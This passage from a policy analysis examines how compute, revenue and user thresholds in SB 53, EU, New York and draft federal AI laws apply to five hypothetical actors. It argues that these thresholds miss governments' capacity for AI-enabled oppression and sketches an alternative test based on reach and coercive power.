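The laboratory has fewer duties than one might expect from its model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's definition of "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party. Developers must publish basic facts about a model only when they deploy it, so a laboratory that keeps its model to itself never has to. Only large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. California would therefore probably hear from the laboratory only after a serious incident.

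New York makes large developers register their owners. According to Morrison Foerster, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. The laboratory is exempt because its revenue is too low, even though outsiders have few other ways to learn who controls it.

The draft Great American AI Act would exempt the laboratory completely. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that even the draft's lighter duties apply only above $50 million in revenue. The draft would also block, for three years, state laws on developing AI models, so the laboratory would probably lose its state duties without gaining federal ones.

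Whether the EU's AI Act covers the laboratory depends on how it uses its model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Using the model to manage clients' investments could therefore bring the laboratory under the Act, while using it only to research the next model probably would not.

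SB 53 misses the university group partly because the law is worded to count only the computing that a developer itself used. The university's revenue is six times California's threshold, and the model its researchers adapted took more than the threshold of 10^26 operations to train. But the group's own computing, which would cost about $2,200 on rented chips, was 100,000 times below that threshold. In the EU, the group would take on a developer's duties only if it used a third of the computing that trained the original model, or about 6.7 × 10^25 operations.

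If the group trained its own language model from scratch, a lower EU threshold could apply. The European Commission generally treats a model that can produce language, images or video as general-purpose once its training exceeds 10^23 operations. Training at that scale would cost about $225,000. A group that released such a model would have to write a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It would also need technical documentation, unless it made the model fully open-source.

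The two treaty proposals cover the ministry only because of its chips. It has twice as many H100s as Aguirre's proposal would allow without a licence or monitoring. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, that proposal would ban only clusters more than about 50 times larger than the ministry's. Neither proposal would stop the ministry from using its chips to read people's messages.

That reading takes surprisingly little computing. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this one needs about 10^12. If the ministry read 2,000 tokens a day (about 1,500 words) for each of 10 million residents, it would need:

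10 million × 2,000 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^22 operations a day

The ministry's 2,000 chips could do this in about 11 hours at a quarter of their top speed. A full year of this work would take 7.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 even if that threshold counted inference. The ministry would also have a good model to use, since Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026.

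The EU's ban on indiscriminate face scraping catches the surveillance firm, and AlgorithmWatch gives Clearview AI as an example. The ban has no exception for the police, but the Future of Privacy Forum finds that it does not seem to cover searches of existing databases. It also permits "targeted" scraping, which can include collecting pictures of a defined group for law enforcement. A government might argue that the members of an opposition party are such a group.

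### What the thresholds measure and what oppression requires

An actor can oppress people only if it has reach over them, some power to coerce them, and few rivals or checks. The existing measures capture little of this.

| What the rule measures | Reach over people | Power to coerce | Few rivals or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, chips or AI spending | No | No | Slightly, since few can afford the frontier |
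| Revenue or market value | Slightly | No | Slightly |
| Monthly users | Yes, but only people who use the service | No | Only with further tests, as in the Digital Markets Act |
| Country | No | Slightly, if the list reflects how governments behave | Slightly, for the same reason |

The ministry is the only one of the five actors that can arrest anyone, but the laboratory spends 300 times as much on AI research as the ministry does, and the surveillance firm has more revenue than the laboratory.

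Rivals and checks on power are the hardest to measure. Stead and Hobbs warn that a company controlling indispensable AI infrastructure could dictate terms to governments and whole industries. But the frontier company would have the same revenue and user numbers with three equally good competitors or with none, and the ministry would have the same chips and budget if the government abolished the courts.

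This is not necessarily a fault in the thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends choosing a measure that matches the rule's purpose, and Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that legislators did not design frontier AI laws to protect privacy or civil rights.

### An illustration of a direct threshold

A threshold aimed at the capacity to oppress could add a test of coercive power to the count of 100,000 people suggested earlier for government systems. This is only an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it. The law would cover an organisation if both of these were true in the same year:

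- It used AI to watch, score or make decisions about at least 100,000 people, or supplied the system or data for doing so.
- It, or the body it supplied, could arrest, fine or deport those people, or deprive them of something they could not easily get elsewhere, such as welfare benefits.

The strength of courts and competitors would affect how strict the duties were, but not whether the law applied. Otherwise a government could escape the law by setting up an appeals board that always agreed with it.

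This test would cover the ministry and the surveillance firm but not the university group. It would cover the frontier company only if its customers had no good alternative. But it would also cover a large hospital that used AI to decide which patients to treat first. It would miss the laboratory, even if the laboratory's director were preparing a coup, because the test is based only on what an organisation already does to people.

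*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers how early an actor can know that a threshold applies, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The ministry could estimate its reach in advance from the population register. Counting passers-by is harder because one commuter may pass 50 cameras. The main difficulty would be outside checking, since the ministry would hold all the records.

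*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the same problem for AI that companies use internally. Criteria based on what a system does target the risk well, but regulators cannot easily verify what companies report. Mechanical measures, such as total inference compute, are easier to verify but may not track the risk. For example, a company that translates novels could use the same 7.3 × 10^24 operations a year as the ministry.

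The ministry could try to evade the threshold by dividing its work among regional agencies, but it would need more than 100 to get each below 100,000 people, and the law could count agencies under common control together. It would be easier to claim that the system is for national security. An essay on Verfassungsblog notes that it is hard in practice to separate national security from ordinary public security. A national security exemption would therefore defeat this threshold, and the law would need judges or inspectors with security clearance instead of an exemption.

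A government might use the law against its critics. A charity that uses AI to study 200,000 complaints about the police would meet the first condition, but the second would protect it because it cannot punish anyone. A popular news service would be more vulnerable, because officials could claim that its readers had no good alternative. The law would need an independent regulator and a right to go to court.

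Under this law, an agency that watched 101,000 people would have every duty, while one that watched 99,000 would have none. Some agencies would probably stay just below the threshold, as French firms did at 49 employees, which would be partly good because fewer people would be watched. Duties could instead grow with the number of decisions an agency makes against people. If outside reviewers checked one in every 500 such decisions, an agency that made 5,000 would face ten reviews and one that made 500,000 would face a thousand.

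Brundage and colleagues suggest another way to reduce errors around a threshold: letting expert regulators grant exemptions quickly. That would help the hospital, but it would also be dangerous because a friendly regulator could exempt the ministry.

### How well the four reasons for using size hold up

The claim that larger actors can do more harm is correct about oppression if "larger" means having power over more people. It is much less convincing if "larger" means having more revenue or compute, as the cases of Clearview and NSO showed.

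Large firms can also more easily afford to comply, which is a good reason to exempt small ones from audits and reports. It is not a reason to exempt them from bans, because refraining from scraping a billion faces costs nothing. Revenue can be a misleading measure of who can afford the paperwork, since a university with $3 billion in revenue may have a research group with a budget of $300,000.

Regulators' shortage of staff is a strong argument for supervising only a few AI developers, but it does not justify exempting governments. A country has far fewer agencies with the power to detain people than it has companies using AI, so independent inspectors could manage the workload.

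The argument from liberty, which Howard also made, is the strongest of the four, because high thresholds leave the university group free to do its research. But the ministry downloaded the same file as the group, so a law that kept open-weight models from the ministry by stopping their release would also keep them from the group. Anyone who wants researchers to have such models must instead limit what the ministry may do with the models.

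### Three ways to combine the rules

**Size thresholds alone** would cover the frontier company and, if they counted spending, the laboratory. They would place almost no burden on small actors. They would not restrain the ministry or the surveillance firm, and they could shift power towards the state, since companies would have to give officials information the public could not see. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state's emergency management and homeland security agency administers the law. That agency is a sensible choice for dealing with catastrophes but an odd one for preventing abuses by security agencies.

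**Bans on certain uses for everyone** would cover the surveillance firm's scraping and the ministry's cameras, whatever either organisation's budget. They would also protect minorities too small to meet a threshold of 100,000 people. Narrow bans would be easy for the university group to obey, but vague ones could burden it as much as any licence. Bans do little about a company or laboratory that gains power without doing anything prohibited, and a list of banned uses is never complete. Article 5, for example, has no ban specifically on reading a whole city's messages. Enforcement can also fail, as it did with Clearview's European fines.

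**Size thresholds with separate limits on governments** would cover the most dangerous actors. The company and the laboratory would report on their models and owners. The ministry would need a court's permission for mass surveillance and would have to let people challenge its decisions. The surveillance firm would still be exempt, unless the limits also stopped agencies from buying illegally collected data. The limits would need to be in a constitution or statute rather than a memorandum.

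This combination also fits the way American law is developing. Maldonado wants frontier laws and rules on discrimination and surveillance to remain separate but refer to each other where appropriate. The draft Great American AI Act would block state laws on developing models but not those on using them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so states could still restrict their own police's use of AI. The draft would also order a study of how the federal government pressures AI companies over their systems' outputs, with recommendations for helping people the government unlawfully censors. Although this is only a study, it covers the government as a possible source of harm, which most frontier AI bills do not.

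The third combination is the best of the three, but it should include a few narrow bans. Without them, a small agency or firm could still do great harm to a small group of people. The limits on governments should depend on an agency's powers, not on its stated purpose for using them.
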